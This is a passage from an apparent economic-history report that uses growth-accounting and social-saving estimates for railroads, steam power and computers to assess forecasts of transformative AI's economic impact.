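The second omission is agglomeration, the advantage firms gain from being near one another. Cheap transport lets them cluster and still reach scattered customers. Crafts cites simulations by Anthony Venables and Michael Gasiorek in which such effects raise the total benefit by up to 50 per cent. But Crafts and Abay Mulatu found that the effect in 1911 Britain was small. Leunig explains that canals already offered good transport there, the same reason that Fogel's saving was small. Even a 50 per cent increase would raise Fogel's estimate only from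 4.7 to about 7 per cent.

### Measuring access to markets

These corrections all start from the freight bill, while Donaldson and Hornbeck started from the price of farmland. Workers and investors can move to wherever the pay or return is better, so they compete away any advantage a place offers them. Land can't move, so its price should rise when a place becomes better connected.

They first calculated what it cost to send a ton of goods between every pair of American counties. They combined digital maps of railroads in 1870 and 1890 with Fogel's rivers and canals, and used rates close to his: 0.63 cents per ton-mile by rail, 0.49 by water and 23.1 by wagon, plus 50 cents each time a load moved on or off a train or vessel. A computer then found the cheapest routes, which took about 5 million calculations. Ten miles by wagon cost about the same as 370 miles by rail or 470 by water, so the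 result depends mainly on how far each county's farms were from the nearest track or waterway. They estimated that distance by averaging over 200 random points in each county.

Next they combined these costs into a measure of each county's market access:

MAₒ = Σ τₒ_d^(−θ) × L_d

The sum runs over all other counties d, each with population L_d. The trade cost τ_od is one plus the freight charge as a fraction of the value of the goods, and the exponent θ sets how sharply trade falls as that cost rises. A county thus has good access if it can trade cheaply with many people.

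Suppose a farming county is 10 miles by wagon from a railroad that runs 500 miles to a city. Sending a ton of goods to the city costs $6.46: $2.31 by wagon, $3.15 by rail and $1 for loading and unloading. Without the railroad, the goods go 40 miles by wagon to a river and 700 miles by boat, which costs $13.67 including loading and unloading. The longer wagon trip accounts for all but 28 cents of the difference. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) reports that the published version of Donaldson and Hornbeck's study valued an average ton of goods at $35 and estimated θ at 8.22. With those values, τ rises from 1.18 to 1.39, and the city's contribution to the county's access falls by 73 per cent.

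Donaldson and Hornbeck then compared changes in access with changes in land values between 1870 and 1890. In the 2013 draft, when a county's access rose by 1 per cent more than that of other counties, the value of its farmland rose by about 1.1 per cent more. Railroad companies may have built lines where they expected land to boom anyway, which would exaggerate the effect. But a county's access also changes when companies build track hundreds of miles away, so Donaldson and Hornbeck repeated the estimate using only changes in access to distant markets. The result was largely the same.

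Finally, they removed every railroad from the 1890 map, recalculated each county's access and used the estimated relationship to work out the loss in land value. The method covers spillovers between counties, because a new line in Iowa changes the access of counties in Ohio. It doesn't cover economies of scale in factories, gains to consumers or the effect of railroads on invention.

In their published 2016 article, Donaldson and Hornbeck found that American farmland would have lost 60 per cent of its value without railroads. Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, gives the corresponding annual loss as 3.2 per cent of GDP. Fogel's comparable figure, for farm goods alone, was 2.7 per cent.

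The estimates changed between drafts. The 2013 version estimated a fall of 63.5 per cent, worth 3.40 per cent of GNP. Earlier versions gave larger dollar losses, mainly because they included the value of farm buildings and fences. Excluding these, as Fogel had done, reduced the total value of farmland by 39 per cent.

In the 2013 draft, better country roads would have offset about 20 per cent of the loss, and Fogel's canals 13 per cent. In the published version, too, neither would have offset much of it. Railroads were hard to replace because there were so many of them. By 1890 the average farm was about 10 miles by wagon from a rail shipping point, and even a greatly extended canal network would have left far more land a long way from a shipping point.

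The method could not have measured a loss above 5.35 per cent of GNP, because that was the rent on all the farmland in the country, and the loss would have reached it only if every acre had become worthless. The closeness of 3.2 to 2.7 per cent is therefore weaker support for Fogel than it seems.

### Gains from firms that were too small

Fogel also assumed, as did Donaldson and Hornbeck, that the economy was efficient, so that the last dollar a firm spent on labour or materials added exactly a dollar of output. Hornbeck and Rotemberg dropped this assumption. If the last dollar adds more than a dollar of output, the firm is using too little of every input. It may be holding back production to keep its price high, or be unable to borrow. Anything that makes such a firm expand raises the country's output by more than the cost of the extra inputs, even if the firm gets no better at its work.

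A hypothetical flour mill sells barrels for $5 each. The wheat, labour and machinery for one more barrel cost $4. Customers also pay $1 for freight, so a barrel costs them $6, and they buy 1,000 a year. A railroad then cuts freight to 50 cents. The mill keeps its price at $5, and its customers now buy 1,200 barrels a year.

The social saving is 50 cents on each of 1,200 barrels, or $600. Correcting for elastic demand, assuming a straight-line demand curve, cuts the gain on freight to $550. But the mill also produces another $1,000 worth of flour with $800 of inputs, which adds $200. The total gain is $750, so the $600 social saving is no longer an upper bound.

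The example also reverses the usual effect of elastic demand, because a stronger response to the price cut can now raise the total gain relative to the social saving. If customers had bought 2,000 barrels, the social saving would have been $1,000 and the total gain $1,750.

This all depends on where the extra $800 of inputs come from. If the mill hires them away from another mill with the same margin, the other mill loses $200 of surplus and the country gains nothing beyond the saving on freight. The country gains more only if the inputs come from firms with smaller margins or are new to the economy, such as workers from abroad.

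To measure such gains, Hornbeck and Rotemberg digitised census tables on manufacturing in 1,802 counties for 1860, 1870 and 1880. Manufacturers' costs averaged about 80 per cent of their revenue, the same proportion as at the invented mill. When a county's access rose by 24 per cent more than others', its factories' revenue grew by 19 per cent more, and their spending on materials, labour and capital grew by 16 to 20 per cent more. The surplus of revenue over cost rose by about 20 per cent. The number of factories increased, but they did not become noticeably more efficient or larger, and their margins stayed the same.

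### Where the 27 per cent comes from

One county can gain at another's expense, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg used a model of trade and migration to estimate the national effect. They estimate that without railroads, aggregate productivity in 1890 would have been lower by 26.7 per cent of GDP, or $3.2 billion a year. They define productivity as the value of output minus what firms paid for inputs. The figure excludes the direct saving on transport, which they treat as an additional gain.

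Three numbers explain most of the 26.7 per cent fall. The average gap across the economy between what inputs added to output and what they cost was 13.2 per cent of sales. Without railroads, the inputs in use would have fallen by 1.11 in logarithms, or about two-thirds. Counties' sales, the basis of their Domar weights, added up to 1.6 times GDP. Multiplying 0.132 by 1.11 and by 1.6 gives a fall of 0.234 in logarithms, or about 21 per cent. The rest comes from inputs that would have moved from counties with large gaps to counties with small ones.

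The gap is not unusual; it was about 30 per cent in American manufacturing in 1997. The estimate is so large because inputs fall, which follows from an assumption about migration. In the model, people leave the country, or never arrive, until the real wages of those who remain are as high as they actually were in 1890. This requires the population to be 66 per cent smaller. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also tried weaker migration responses.

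| Assumed fall in population | Productivity loss (% of GDP) | Fall in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 26.7 | None |
| 51% | 20 | 13% |
| 33% | 14 | 22% |
| None | 5.5 | 33% |

The 33 per cent case removes immigrants and the American-born white children of immigrants. Hornbeck and Rotemberg regard the first and last rows as extremes and expect the truth to lie between them. The first row is hard to believe literally, because in that scenario railroads built after 1860 explain 84 per cent of America's population growth over the next thirty years, which leaves little room for growth through births.

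The productivity loss in the last row is small, but real wages fall by a third because nobody leaves, people crowd into places that boats can reach, and goods become more expensive. In the first row, workers lose nothing by assumption, and the loss is mostly a much smaller US economy.

The estimated loss also depends on the measured gaps. Hornbeck and Rotemberg had detailed cost data only for manufacturing and assumed that farms and other businesses in the same county had the same distortions. The loss is 16.5 per cent if only manufacturing had them, and zero if no one did. They also assumed constant returns to scale, so that in an efficient economy payments to inputs would use up all revenue. Any cost that the census missed would therefore be counted as a gap. Capital is the hardest input to measure, but assuming no distortion in its use still leaves a loss of 20.2 per cent.

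Their 99 per cent confidence interval, 24.7 to 26.9 per cent, covers only chance variation in the sample of industries. It's much narrower than the range of estimates that different assumptions produce.

The estimated loss has barely changed between versions of the paper. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2019), in *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing*, put it at 25 per cent with free migration and 5.3 per cent with a fixed population. The 2024 estimates are 26.7 and 5.5 per cent, and Hornbeck rounded the free-migration figure to 27 in a lecture in November 2025. Fogel's canals are no better a substitute for railroads here than in the study of farmland, as they would have reduced the loss only to 23.5 per cent.

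### How large the correction is, and who could have known it

Hornbeck and Rotemberg add their 5.5 per cent to Fogel's 2.7 per cent for farm goods and conclude that the gain was about triple his estimate. Since their figure covers the whole economy, his 4.7 per cent for all freight is a fairer starting point. Adding it to their results gives about 10 per cent of GNP with a fixed population, 19 per cent with a third fewer people, and 31 per cent with free migration. The true gain would then be two to seven times the social saving. David's factor of ten no longer looks absurd, although most of the increase comes from people moving to America rather than from the economies of scale he described.

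The correction was positive for railroads because they drew more people and materials into firms that were too small. A technology that reduced the amount of work firms wanted done, or moved workers from firms with large gaps to firms with small ones, could be worth less than its social saving.

Even with the largest correction, the railroads' contribution to growth is far below the rates that define transformative AI. Spread over the sixty years to 1890, 31 per cent of GNP comes to about 0.6 percentage points of growth a year, compared with less than 0.1 for Fogel's estimate. In the free-migration case, total output would have fallen by more than 31 per cent, because the country would have had less than half as many people. If output had fallen by two-thirds, in line with inputs, the railroads would account for just under 2 percentage points of growth a year.

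People living through the railroad boom could have worked out part of the correction from the census. From 1850 it published manufacturers' revenue, wages, material costs and capital, enough to show that revenue exceeded costs. But the methods for calculating the national gain from that margin came more than a century later. Railroad profits did not reveal the size of the gain either. Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculate that the railroads returned 48 per cent a year to society in 1890 and that their owners received only 7 per cent of that return.

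The harder part was predicting how many people would come, which economists still can't settle even with the full historical record. More than half of the gain also depended on track that hadn't been built by 1860. With only the railroads of that year, the economy of 1890 would have been missing 15.6 of the 26.7 points.

Growth accounting would not have revealed the railroads' role at the time. An accountant who weighted each input by what firms paid for it would have counted the extra workers as growth in labour and the surplus they produced as TFP growth in flour mills and other factories, attributing neither to railroads.

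## Steam power in Britain, 1760–1910

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and historians long regarded it as the machine that drove the Industrial Revolution. In 1978 the economic historian G. N. von Tunzelmann estimated the social saving of Britain's steam engines in 1800 compared with water and wind power. Leunig reports that the saving was about 0.2 per cent of GDP, and that Watt's improvements on earlier designs accounted for about half of it. Another historian, Dan Bogart, valued England's turnpikes (toll roads) at 1.65 per cent of national income in 1815, about eight times the percentage for steam engines.

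The figure is small partly because it is for 1800, when Watt's engines still supplied only about 12,000 horsepower. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, points out that von Tunzelmann also relied on a count that missed nearly half of the engines built in the eighteenth century. But even twice the saving would be less than half a per cent of GDP.

### How steam spread

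*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) covers steam power up to 1910, using horsepower figures that the historian John Kanefsky compiled. The table gives the slightly revised figures from the published article, Crafts (2004). The costs are in the prices of the time and include fuel, labour, interest and wear. They apply to a textile mill in a district with cheap coal, except for 1760, when the typical engine pumped water out of a mine.

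| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Annual cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907–10 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 |

Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830. In 1870, mines and cotton mills still used almost half of all steam power, and according to Crafts, farms and most services used hardly any.

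### What steam added to growth

Crafts estimated how many percentage points steam added to annual growth in output per worker. The 2003 paper covered stationary engines and railways, and the published version added steamships.

| | 1760–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary engines | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Railways | – | – | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
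| Steamships | – | – | – | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | **0.01** | **0.02** | **0.20** | **0.41** | **0.31** |

Each figure combines capital deepening with TFP growth. Between 1800 and 1830, for example, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and steam engines accounted for 0.4 per cent of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution from capital deepening of 0.02 percentage points a year. If horsepower per worker had grown ten times as fast, the contribution would have been less than 0.2 points.

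Crafts used social savings to estimate the TFP part. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, a saving of £3.9. Multiplying this by the 9.659 million horsepower in use gives £37.67 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Spread over forty years, this adds 0.05 percentage points to annual growth. Capital deepening added another 0.09, giving the total of 0.14 in the table.

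Von Tunzelmann compared steam with water and wind, whereas this calculation compares the steam power of 1910 with that of 1870. It therefore measures only the gain from improving the engines and excludes the gain from having them at all.

Railways added more to growth than stationary engines did until 1870, because investors built them quickly. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30 per cent of GDP. After 1870 their contribution fell, because most of the network was complete and its productivity was growing more slowly.

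### Why the effect took eighty years

Steam's contribution peaked in 1850–70. Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years, roughly the time from Watt's patent to 1850. The abstract of the published article gives about a hundred years, which is the time from the patent to 1870.

The main obstacle was fuel. Engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. Watt cut this to 12.5 pounds, but his engines used low-pressure steam, and large further fuel savings required high pressure. Engineers in Cornwall had high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century, because coal was expensive there and the tin mines needed pumping. Lancashire's mill owners had cheap coal and needed very steady power, so the Cornish design was uneconomic for them. High pressure became economic in textile mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s. Coal use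 then fell to about 5 pounds, and to 2 pounds by the early twentieth century.

According to *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002), water power cost less than steam until the 1830s in most of the textile industry, which later became one of steam's largest users. Factory owners with a good river site had little reason to switch. As a result, steam engines made up only about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital stock in 1830 and 2.5 per cent in 1870.

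Steamships took even longer to become practical for long voyages. Early ones carried so much coal that they had little room for cargo. In 1870 the longest profitable voyage was about 3,500 miles, and steamships could not reach the Far East profitably until the 1890s.

### An illustration: forecasts from 1800, 1830 and 1850

The forecasts below are a hypothetical exercise using Crafts's data. In each of these years, an observer uses Crafts's method to forecast how much stationary engines will save in 1870, compared with the observer's own year. The observer assumes that horsepower will keep growing, and its real cost will keep falling, at the rates of the preceding period (1760–1800, 1800–30 or 1830–50). The forecast saving is the expected fall in cost multiplied by the expected horsepower.

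| Year of forecast | Horsepower expected in 1870 | Expected fall in real cost | Actual fall in real cost | Forecast saving as a share of the actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 1.05 million | 86% | 61% | 88% |
| 1830 | 1.30 million | 2% | 60% | 3% |
| 1850 | 1.44 million | 21% | 50% | 37% |

The horsepower forecasts are fairly good. Crafts puts the steam engines in use in 1870 at 1.67 million horsepower, and even the forecast made seventy years earlier was almost two-thirds of that. The cost forecasts are much worse, because costs fell quickly after Watt's invention, stalled for thirty years and then fell quickly again.

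The forecast made in 1800 comes closest only because it underestimates the number of engines and overestimates the fall in cost, and the two errors nearly cancel. The same observer would have predicted a saving for 1830 that was almost thirty times too large. Anyone who checked that prediction in 1830 would have had good reason to stop expecting costs to fall, shortly before high-pressure engines made them fall again. A forecast for 1870 made in 1830, with thirty more years of data, would have been far worse than the one made in 1800.

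A forecaster using a simpler method might have assumed that steam would keep adding as much to growth as it had in the preceding period. This gives forecasts of 0.01 percentage points a year from 1800, 0.02 from 1830 and 0.20 from 1850. The peak contribution was 0.41, which is about forty, twenty and two times these forecasts.

Even a perfect forecast for stationary engines would have captured only 0.12 of the 0.41 points, since most of the rest came from railways. Britain had no railway industry to measure in 1800, and its first major line opened only in 1830.

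Real observers would also have had much worse data. Economists reconstructed British GDP for these years long afterwards. The government began counting factory horsepower in 1838, but covered only textile mills until 1860. Its return for 1850 lists 108,000 horsepower, about a third of a later estimate for all industry. In Suffolk, it lists three engines totalling 17 horsepower, all in silk mills, whereas Bottomley found 66 engines totalling 697 horsepower.

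However, all of these forecasts would have correctly ruled out steam soon raising British growth to 20 per cent a year, and that kind of question matters most for transformative AI. The largest error in forecasting steam's yearly contribution to growth from its past contributions was only 0.4 percentage points.

### The puzzle for the definition of transformative AI

Definitions of transformative AI use the Industrial Revolution as their benchmark. Steam is the technology most associated with that revolution, but it never added even half a percentage point to Britain's annual growth, less than computing added in the United States in 1974–90. Crafts concludes that steam cannot be the main explanation for British growth in the nineteenth century.

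Steam's contribution looks larger when compared with growth at the time. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, reports that output per worker grew by 0.31 per cent a year in 1800–30 and by 0.92 per cent in 1830–60, a rise of 0.61 percentage points. Steam explains almost none of the growth before 1830, but its contribution then rose from 0.02 points to an average of about 0.27. That increase accounts for roughly two-fifths of the acceleration, or about a sixth without capital deepening, which Fogel would have left out.

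Bottomley argues that Britain used more steam power than Crafts thought. Kanefsky's total for 1870 relied on a government return that left out many workplaces. Bottomley searched newspapers, directories and engine makers' records for every stationary engine in Suffolk and found 5,186 horsepower in use, compared with 1,792 in the return. He then applied Suffolk's rate of omission to manufacturing across the United Kingdom and made smaller corrections for other industries. This raised the national total by 60 per cent, to 3.3 million horsepower.

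One farming county is a weak basis for a national estimate, and inspectors may have counted the engines of Lancashire's big cotton mills more fully. But Suffolk was one of only eight English counties to submit a complete return, so omissions elsewhere could have been worse. Bottomley also leaves out portable engines, which were common on farms. If the 60 per cent figure is right and Crafts's figures for 1850–70 rise in proportion, stationary engines added about 0.19 points a year instead of 0.12, and steam as a whole added about 0.48, which makes little difference to the puzzle.

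**Does the method leave out most of steam's value?** Bottomley also objects that water and wind often could not have replaced steam at any price. From 1875, four steam pumping stations totalling 2,528 horsepower moved London's sewage out of the city. A better-than-average waterwheel supplied 40 horsepower, and London's small rivers probably had no site for even one. In the market town of Bury St Edmunds, engineers advised in 1858 that the river could not power the town's water supply, which needed only about 8 horsepower.

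This objection is weak for 1800, when waterwheels supplied more than three times as much power as steam, but much stronger for 1870, when steam supplied nine times as much as water and many cities had no river sites left. Some of the benefit also lay outside GDP. Bottomley cites an estimate that spending on sanitation accounts for up to 60 per cent of the fall in urban death rates in England between 1861 and 1900.

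Crafts's results also depend on dividing the period into stages. His savings for the five stages add up to about 3.5 per cent of GDP. His productivity figures imply that the real cost of steam power fell about fifteenfold between 1760 and 1910, so supplying all the horsepower of 1910 at the 1760 cost would have taken an extra 27 per cent of GDP. If the elasticity of demand is 1, the true gain is about 5 per cent. The stage-by-stage total is lower because Crafts values Watt's improvements by the few engines running in 1800, although later engineers built on Watt's design.

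None of these figures includes spillovers. Crafts argues that spillovers were negligible before 1850. The major textile inventions had all begun with other sources of power, so they did not depend on steam. Railways had little effect on where industry settled, because Birmingham and Manchester had already grown up around canals. The argument is convincing for the years before 1830, when there was too little steam power to have changed other industries much. It is less convincing for the 1840s. In 1846 a steam mill opened in Ipswich with about 128 horsepower, more than all the town's windmills had supplied five years earlier.

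Crafts thinks spillovers may have been much larger after 1850. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, gave smoother power and used less fuel. The economists Nathan Rosenberg and Manuel Trajtenberg argue that it helped factories grow and cluster. Steamships also let countries specialise in what they made best. Bottomley cites American evidence of such gains inside factories, from a study of an 1899 government survey in which machine production took 85 per cent less time than hand production. According to the study, inanimate power accounted for a third of that gain, and steam had a much larger effect than water.

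Even with very large spillovers, steam would not have come close to Cotra's threshold of at least 20 per cent growth a year. If steam had caused all the growth in output per worker in 1830–60, it would have added only 0.92 percentage points to annual growth.

The numbers best fit the view that the Industrial Revolution had many causes. Crafts estimates that output per worker grew by 0.78% a year between 1780 and 1860, with six modernising industries (cotton, wool, iron, canals, shipping and railways) together contributing 0.46 percentage points and productivity gains in the rest of the economy another 0.22.

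Britain's slow economic growth also greatly understates what technology and investment achieved. The population grew by 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice as fast as the earlier economy could have sustained without falling wages. Crafts calculates that in earlier centuries the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25 per cent. Instead, real wages rose by about 12 per cent. Very little of the difference between these two outcomes came from steam.

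In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) describes the essence of the Industrial Revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention", not fast growth in the short run. Earlier bursts of innovation had died out, but this one continued. Growth accounting has no separate term for such a change and would have recorded its effects decades later, as TFP growth in many different industries.

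The tenfold acceleration in Cotra's definition therefore combines the effects of many technologies over about 150 years, none of which would have met the threshold alone. An AI that affected growth only as much as steam did would be a general-purpose technology but would not be transformative. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, similarly distinguishes general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, from revolutionary ones, and argues that AI could be both. The IMF (2025) describes AI as both a general-purpose technology and a new method of invention. If AI affects growth mainly through invention, the history of steam engines is a poor guide to the size of that effect, and the contribution that growth accounting attributes directly to AI would omit much of it.

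## Computers and the productivity paradox, 1987–2005

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had spent heavily on computers, yet productivity growth had slowed, a combination economists called the productivity paradox. Crafts and Woltjer put growth in output per hour at 3.29 per cent a year in 1960–73 and 1.51 per cent in 1973–89.

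The productivity paradox is a good test of growth accounting as a forecasting tool because economists applied the method to computers while firms were still adopting them, and published projections that anyone can now check.

### Why computers seemed to add so little

*Information Technology and Productivity*, a review of the paradox, grouped the explanations under measurement errors, lags, redistribution and mismanagement. Redistribution means a firm uses computers to win customers from its rivals without adding to total output. Mismanagement means managers buy computers that don't pay for themselves. If either was the main cause, computers really were worth little to the economy.

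In 1994, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve argued for a simpler explanation, that firms still had too few computers to matter. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), they recalled having found no puzzle, "just unrealistic expectations". The stock of computer hardware grew by 17.5 per cent a year in 1991–95, but hardware earned only 1.4 per cent of business income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

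Mismeasurement probably hid part of the productivity gain from computers. Banks and other service firms were among the main buyers, and the output of services is hard to measure. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis also did not count firms' software as investment until 1999, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026). The paper lists better statistics among the reasons economists eventually resolved the paradox.

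Paul David, who had criticised Fogel's railroad estimate, argued in 1990 that the gains from computers were delayed, as those from electric motors had been. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines to suit the flow of work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. This required redesigning the factory and became common only in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations.

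*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) reports that TFP in American manufacturing grew by 0.5 per cent a year in 1899–1919 and 5.3 per cent in 1919–29. David and Gavin Wright compared industries that had adopted individual motors to different degrees, and their results imply that the motors accounted for 2.4 percentage points of the later rate. Manufacturing was about 30 per cent of GDP, so the motors would have added about 0.7 points a year to national growth.

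The size of electricity's effect is uncertain. Crafts put its total contribution in the 1920s at 0.98 percentage points a year, but Crafts and Woltjer later put it at 0.37, including spillovers. The comparison between electricity and computers also gave no date by which computers should raise productivity.

### The gains from using computers and from making them

Oliner and Sichel divided the contribution of information technology (IT), meaning computer hardware, software and communications equipment, into two parts. The first is capital deepening, which they measured by multiplying the growth of each kind of equipment per hour worked by that equipment's share of income.

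Nobody can observe that share directly, so they worked out what the equipment had to earn to be worth buying. In 1997 a personal computer had to earn about 68 per cent of its value in a year: about 4 per cent as the normal return on capital, 30 per cent to cover depreciation, and 34 per cent to offset the falling price of computers.

This calculation assumes that firms buy computers only as long as they return at least as much as other investments. It can't test the charge of mismanagement, because it credits every computer with a normal return. Any waste would appear as lower TFP growth elsewhere in the economy.

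The second part is TFP growth in making computers and the chips inside them. Oliner and Sichel inferred this from how fast prices fell relative to input costs. By this measure, chipmakers' TFP grew by 45 per cent a year in 1996–99. Their Domar weight was only 0.9 per cent, so this added about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. About 60 per cent of the chips went into computers, and the table counts only those.

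| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening from IT | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| TFP in making computers and their chips | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| **Total from IT** | **0.62** | **0.69** | **1.41** |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.43 | 1.61 | 2.66 |

After 1995, growth in output per hour rose by 1.05 points, and IT accounted for 0.72 of them, or about two-thirds.

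Other economists got quite different results from similar data. For 1996–98, Oliner and Sichel estimated that using computer hardware added 0.58 points a year to output growth. Karl Whelan estimated 0.82 points, and Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated 0.36. They disagreed about how fast old computers lose their usefulness, whether new ones become productive at once, and whether output should include the services of people's own homes. Robert Gordon argued in 1999 that improvements in making computers explained the whole rise in the underlying trend, so using computers had added nothing to the trend's rise. He attributed the rest of the speedup in growth to the business cycle. A few months later the government revised the national accounts, and Gordon's estimate of the rise in the trend went from 0.3 to 0.5 points, more than improvements in making computers could explain.

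For Crafts, the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers so soon. On his figures, IT added 0.69 percentage points a year to growth as early as 1974–90, more than steam ever added in Britain, although the microchip dated only from 1959. The comparison slightly favours computers, because Crafts had quality-adjusted prices for computers but not for steam engines or electric motors. He estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to IT's contribution. Without it, IT before 1995 would be about level with electricity in 1899–1929 and still far ahead of steam.

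Crafts's argument explains why computers had not contributed more to growth by 1987, but no one could have used it then to predict that their contribution was about to double.

### The social saving from IT

Bayoumi and Haacker (2002), in *It's Not What You Make, It's How You Use IT*, calculated the social saving from IT in 41 countries. Unlike Fogel, they allowed for elastic demand, estimating that a 1 per cent fall in price raised purchases of communications equipment by 0.9 per cent and of hardware by 1.3 per cent. By 1999 the fall in IT prices since 1992 was worth 4.1 per cent of American GDP. Fogel's estimate for railroad freight was 4.7 per cent, but that gain took sixty years to build up.

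Crafts converted the savings into annual rates and compared them with growth accounts by Bart van Ark and colleagues.

| Percentage points a year | Capital, 1995–2000 | TFP, 1995–2000 | Growth-accounting total | Social saving, 1992–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.86 | 0.43 | 1.29 | 0.59 |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| Ireland | 0.80 | 3.02 | 3.82 | 0.39 |

Some of the difference comes from the dates, because IT contributed less in the early 1990s. Combining van Ark's averages for 1990–95 and 1995–2000 gives rough totals of 1.04 points for the United States and 2.79 for Ireland over 1992–99.

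For the United States, most of the remaining gap comes from the treatment of capital. IT capital contributes about 0.69 of the 1.04 points, and a social saving excludes that contribution. The other 0.35 points are TFP, which is less than the social saving of 0.59. Crafts would expect TFP to be the smaller figure in a country that buys more IT than it makes, because its buyers also gain when imported equipment gets cheaper.

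In Ireland, capital accounts for only about 0.56 of the 2.79 points, and trade is the main cause of the gap. In 2000 Ireland made IT goods worth 14.2 per cent of its GDP but bought IT goods worth only 1.4 per cent. The price of the goods it made was falling by 18 per cent a year relative to other prices.

Suppose a country exports a million computers at $1,000 each and spends the $1 billion on imported food and oil. The next year its workers make two million, but the world price halves. At the old prices, the country's output has risen by $1 billion, but it still earns only $1 billion and can buy no more food and oil than before. The whole gain has gone to foreign buyers of computers. Economists say the country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, have worsened.

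Bayoumi and Haacker found this pattern in several countries in 1996–2000. Productivity gains in making IT added 6.7 percentage points a year to GDP growth in Singapore, but falling IT prices added only 0.3 points to growth in what Singaporeans could buy. In Australia, which made very little IT, the figures were 0.03 and 0.25. The largest effects of computers on GDP were in a few exporting countries, but most of the benefit went elsewhere.

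These social savings, like Fogel's, leave out spillovers and reveal little about uses that are just beginning. In 2000 Oliner and Sichel made a similar estimate for online commerce. They took a high figure for 1999 sales, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online saved 10 per cent of the cost. The saving came to $15 billion, or 0.2 per cent of business output. They expected online sales to grow quickly, but the calculation could not show how far.

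### The productivity J-curve

When a firm buys a computer, the national accounts record an investment, but they mostly omit the intangible capital the firm creates by retraining staff and redesigning procedures around the computer. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed how this omission distorts measured productivity. While firms build intangible capital, they use workers and machines without adding to recorded output, so measured TFP growth is too low. Later, the intangible capital raises recorded output, but growth accountants never counted it as an input, so they attribute the extra output to TFP and measured TFP growth is too high. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, like a letter J.

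An imaginary company with a fixed workforce and fixed machinery produces $100 million of goods a year. For three years it diverts $4 million worth of work a year into reorganising itself. Each dollar spent this way raises output by 25 cents in every later year.

| Year | Recorded output ($ million) | Unrecorded investment ($ million) | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 96 | 4 | −4.0% |
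| 2 | 97 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 98 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 103 | 0 | 5.1% |

The company's true TFP is constant. Its full output, including the unrecorded investment, is $100 million in year 1 and then rises by $1 million a year. All of the increase comes from the return on its intangible capital. An accountant who misses that capital records a slump followed by a boom. Measured growth is already too high in years 2 and 3, while the company is still reorganising, because the return on intangible capital is growing and the investment in it is not.

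Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson adjusted American data for the intangible capital that accompanies hardware and software, and found that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than in the official figures. They inferred this capital from firms' stock-market values, reasoning that investors pay for assets that the accounts omit.

The estimated effect of computers on growth depends heavily on the size of the hidden costs. In an earlier calculation, Michael Kiley of the Federal Reserve assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's normal work. He estimated that computers had reduced growth by 0.27 percentage points a year in 1985–98 and would add about half a point once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel thought that this overstated the temporary costs, because firms keep paying for training, support and maintenance long after they install a system, so these costs would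 not fall away as they do in Kiley's model.

Some economists blamed the productivity slowdown of the 1970s on the effort of learning to use IT. Oliner and Sichel cite two replies. Samuel Kortum doubted that this effort was large enough to explain the slowdown, and Andreas Hornstein showed that the result depended heavily on how one models learning.

A more basic problem with using the J-curve to forecast is that measured productivity looks equally poor whether firms are building valuable intangible capital or wasting money. Stock prices can help tell the two apart, but they are themselves forecasts. In 1999 they would have implied that technology firms had a huge amount of intangible capital, shortly before many of those firms' shares collapsed. The same problem affects recent claims that AI has passed the low point of its own J-curve.

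### What growth accountants predicted

In 1995 the growth accounts showed no sign of the coming boom. IT's contribution in 1991–95 was only 0.07 percentage points higher than in 1974–90. Growth in the stock of computer hardware had slowed from 31 to 17.5 per cent a year, and TFP growth in chipmaking from 31 to 23 per cent. A forecaster who assumed that IT would keep contributing as much as in 1991–95 would have predicted half of what it added in 1996–99.

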